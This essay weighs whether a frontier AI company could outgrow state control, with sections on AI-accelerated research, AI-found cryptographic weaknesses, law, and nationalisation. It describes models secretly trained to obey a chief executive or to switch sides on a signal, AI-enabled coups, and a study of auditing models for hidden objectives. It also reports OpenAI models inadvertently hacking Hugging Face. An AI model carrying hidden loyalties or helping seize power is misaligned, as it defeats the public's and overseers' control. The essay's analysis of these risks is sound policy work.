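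Some technology companies do seem unusual in that they can cut off a working military service within seconds, without first getting a government's consent. A bank can act that fast, but its regulator can remove its managers. Lockheed's regulator and dominant customer are part of the same government, and anything it withheld would take months to matter. Governments have much less experience supervising cloud and satellite companies this way. They could gain it, as they did with banks, but the banking rules came only after a crisis.

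Weinberger also pointed out that companies can now develop such technology with private capital, so a ministry lacks the rights it could have demanded if it had funded the work.

The table compares the industries on four questions. It gives no index for frontier AI in military use because there are no reliable market shares.

| Industry | How few suppliers | How long to replace one | Who controls the product after sale | How states gained or regained control |
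|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractors | Five large ones; one to three for many weapons | Years | The US military decides on its use; the maker often controls repair data | Blocking mergers, being the main customer, buying data rights early |
| Oil companies before the 1970s | Seven dominant firms | Iran failed to do so between 1951 and 1953; in the 1970s ownership changed quickly but expertise took years | The buyer | Nationalisation, once there were other buyers and the companies could not make up lost supply |
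| Large banks | Many, but a few with ties to all the rest | Overnight with a procedure, as for Washington Mutual | The bank | Takeover powers, capital rules, plans for failure |
| East India Company | One, by charter | Decades | The company's officials in India | Conditions on loans and charter renewals, then a takeover |
| Advanced chipmaking | TSMC: index about 5,350; ASML: 10,000 | Many years | Buyers control chips; machines need ASML's servicing | Export licences, subsidies for new factories |
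| Cloud computing | Index about 1,360 worldwide; four suppliers on the Pentagon's joint contract | Months to years for each system | The cloud company, within reach of its home state | Contract terms, court orders, backup suppliers |
| Space launch | SpaceX flew 11 of 12 big US security missions in 2025 | Years | The customer, once its satellite is in orbit | Certifying competitors and reserving launches for them |
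| Frontier AI | A few leading developers | More than six months for Claude at the Pentagon | The developer if it hosts the model; otherwise the customer, until it needs a newer version | Switching suppliers, export orders |

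## Whether advanced AI would shift power from states to companies

Governments eventually brought oil companies, banks and the East India Company under control, partly because their courts, police and soldiers did not answer to those companies. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks advanced AI could remove that advantage. She described how the leading AI company might become too strong for any state to check in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026).

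### How one company could outgrow its government

Cotra starts by arguing that states will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. Auditors may need it to spot fraud too fast and subtle for people to follow. Eventually every army would depend on AI to hold off other countries' AI-run armies.

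This dependence gives no single company much power while several sell equally good AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, Cotra notes. But AI is starting to do AI research, and the faster that research goes, the more a lead of a few months is worth. If d is the leader's lead in months and v is how fast models improve, in points per month on some scale of ability, the gap in ability is roughly

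G = v × d.

The faster AI improves, the larger the capability lead a company gets from the same head start. A company three months ahead leads by three points if AI capability rises by one point a month, and by thirty if it rises by ten. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that whichever company leads when AI matches people at AI research will soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

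That company could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would have no adequate substitute. If it had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would depend on systems that he or she controlled. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra calls this plausible if progress is fast enough. In either case, the government would fail to override the company, because the officials who went to its control room would have to rely on the company's own AI or face weapons they could not match.

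### Do states need AI to defend themselves?

There is good evidence that AI makes attacks on computer networks cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that imitated a small, weakly defended network. The hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

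The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because nobody was defending the network, the test also can't show whether a good human team could have stopped the attack alone or would have needed AI too.

Security officials and companies already advise using AI for defence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged leaders in a joint statement to use AI "deliberately to strengthen defense", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue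 dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The letter is weaker evidence because some of these companies sell AI for defence, but it did follow a real incident. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Cotra's argument assumes that defenders need the best AI available. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, because they can read their own source code and fix a program before they release it. If a model one year behind the attacker's is good enough for this, a state can choose among many suppliers, including makers of models it can run on its own machines. If defenders need the same model as the attacker, the company that makes it decides who can defend themselves. OpenAI made such a choice in September,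 when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### How fast a lead could grow

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data, and took no payment.

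METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

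At 1.9 times the old pace, a three-month lead that used to be worth 3 points would be worth 5.7. That matters to customers choosing a model but would not leave a state helpless. Cotra is worried about what happens if the acceleration compounds, in which case, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. If the pace doubled every six months, the same three-month lead would be worth 16 times as much after two years, compared with only twice as much if the pace stayed at about twice the old one. One year of faster progress is too little to show which of these will happen.

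The formula also assumes that the lead stays the same length. If the leader's pace of research doubles to two points a month while its competitor's stays at one, a 3-point gap becomes 15 points in a year. If both speed up equally, the competitor stays three months behind, and it might catch up by hiring the leader's staff or copying its methods. METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment can't show whether the gap between the leading companies is growing.

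Outsiders cannot check much of this either. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted. But a legislator who wants to know how fast the company is moving has to trust the judgement of METR, which could see only what the company let it see.

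Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration due to AI as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a risk report that predated the filing, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

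### Who learned first that the codes were weak

In the twentieth century, governments often knew more about codes than anyone else. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed a form of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before American academics published the idea. In 2026, as far as the public record shows, two companies learned of a weakness before any government.

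Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, consulted it about "what to disclose and when", and were keeping their methods secret. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Delay therefore puts more data at risk even if nobody can use the weaknesses yet.

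The official message was confusing at first. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), one notice from the agency described "a significant threat", while a statement it issued the same day with two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that officials and the companies then coordinated their statements of 5 December to calm the public.

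The companies cooperated with the government throughout, so they did not sideline it. But the government learned about a threat to its secrets because two companies chose to report it. Outsiders cannot tell how long the companies had known, because they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. The National Security Agency may already have known of the weaknesses, which would make the companies' knowledge less remarkable, but it would be unlikely to have disclosed this.

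Foreign governments were in a weaker position. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So a close ally depended on Washington for the details. Other governments can follow the public advice without knowing the reason for it, but they can't tell which of their systems to change first. On the question of who knows more, this evidence fits the instrument view better than the rival-power view.

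In July Anthropic had published two other attacks it found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing harmless findings and keeping dangerous ones secret is a sensible policy, but it leaves the most important knowledge with a few companies and the officials they tell.

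Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is modest evidence that neither was far ahead of the other. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, so the evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### What a state can still reach

Even the company in Cotra's scenario would have buildings and staff. Its data centres would use as much electricity as a city, and it would need new chips, which come from a few factories. A government can cut the electricity, and police could arrest the company's executives. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June showed how quickly such powers can work. Secret weapons would take time to build, because even a perfect design needs factories, materials and testing, which are all difficult to hide.

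These powers work best before a state comes to depend on the company. If the police, the electricity grid and the army already run on the company's AI, cutting off its data centres would disable them too. A government could preserve its ability to act by keeping a version of its vital systems that runs without the company, much as the invented defence ministry could keep a standby copy of its logistics system. The government would have to pay for this backup years before needing it, and accept worse performance in the meantime.

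Competition between AI companies protects the state only while their products can replace each other. A competitor whose AI can't stop the leader's AI isn't a second supplier of defence, so it adds nothing to the government's bargaining power. Deliberately keeping several companies level would be hard, and Cotra thinks it would also make AI more dangerous, because companies in a close race have less time to make their models safe.

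Governments can also test models, as Britain has shown, but what they find depends heavily on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A government evaluator with the same access as an ordinary customer might therefore miss the kind of hidden loyalty that Cotra fears, and it can't test a model it doesn't know exists.

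### Coups from the boardroom or the palace

Advanced AI could help someone inside the government seize power, although the usual question is whether a company could overpower the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Would-be dictators have always needed help from soldiers and officials, and have failed when too many of them refused. If AI could do their work, a few leaders might no longer need their cooperation.

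Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others then adopt, for example by training a military system to switch sides on a signal. Or a small group could have sole use of AI exceptionally good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. A company's chief executive is well placed to create a secret loyalty, because the company trains the model, while a president is better placed to order the armed forces to adopt AI that obeys the president.

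The remedies they propose apply to both companies and governments. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with coups and have outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and no small group should have sole access to the most powerful systems.

Cotra similarly wants companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. This would help against a clear attempt to seize power but would be harder to apply when the law is disputed. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, and a model acting before either ruling would have had to choose its own interpretation of the law. If it always deferred to the executive branch, this safeguard would protect the public from the company but not from the president.

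Cotra also proposes that companies sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, which would prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself. But the rule would have required OpenAI to sell Astra's full hacking ability to the public, and it would require a company whose model can break encryption to sell that model too. Limiting such sales to vetted defenders in several countries would reduce this danger, though someone would have to choose the defenders. Both proposals need a third party to verify compliance.

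### What the law allows

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

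Under these laws, the public mainly learns what companies say they are doing. The laws would help officials notice trouble sooner, but they don't create a regulator that approves models before release. They probably would not have required Anthropic and OpenAI to report the weaknesses in cryptography, since a mathematical discovery is not obviously a safety incident.

In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In December, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, appealed to the accord when he urged the companies to act responsibly with their discoveries.

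Three proposals from members of Congress would go much further, but none was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

| Proposal | Main feature | Bearing on Cotra's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Officials would have to decide what counts as dangerous case by case |
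| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A company could avoid needing approval by using a model only internally, unless the rule also covered internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could learn of internal models and slow a runaway lead |

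The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Cotra's concern, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in nearly three years.

Until then, Washington could use export controls. But it designed them to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to restricting a company that uses its best model only in the United States with American staff.

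### Taking the companies over

If a company might become more powerful than the state, the most direct remedy is for the state to own or command it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, perhaps through contracts like those it has with arms makers. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that a technology of such military importance belongs under an elected government's chain of command. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A single government project would also have less reason to neglect safety to beat a domestic competitor.

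A president probably couldn't take over an AI company without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can already put great pressure on a company without owning it. Partial control may therefore come well before any formal takeover.

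The main objection is that nationalisation would give one executive branch the power that critics don't trust a company to hold. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worried that the executive branch would then control model releases and the details of what the most advanced AI is trained to value. In March the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A machine-written summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) gives an estimate of $30 billion, a few percent of a year's defence budget, for having AI process the footage from every American CCTV camera. A private AI company can refuse to help with mass surveillance and publicly explain why. The head of a government laboratory could resign in protest,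 but the president would appoint a successor.

This objection is strong against a laboratory that answers only to the president, but the state can own a dangerous technology in other ways. In 1946 Congress moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian commission whose five members needed Senate approval. A joint committee of Congress had a legal right to be kept informed, and private companies still ran many of the plants under contract. A similar commission for AI could give courts and legislators their own evaluators and require several officials to agree before anyone changed what a model is trained to obey. These safeguards would be much weaker if the president could dismiss the commissioners at will.
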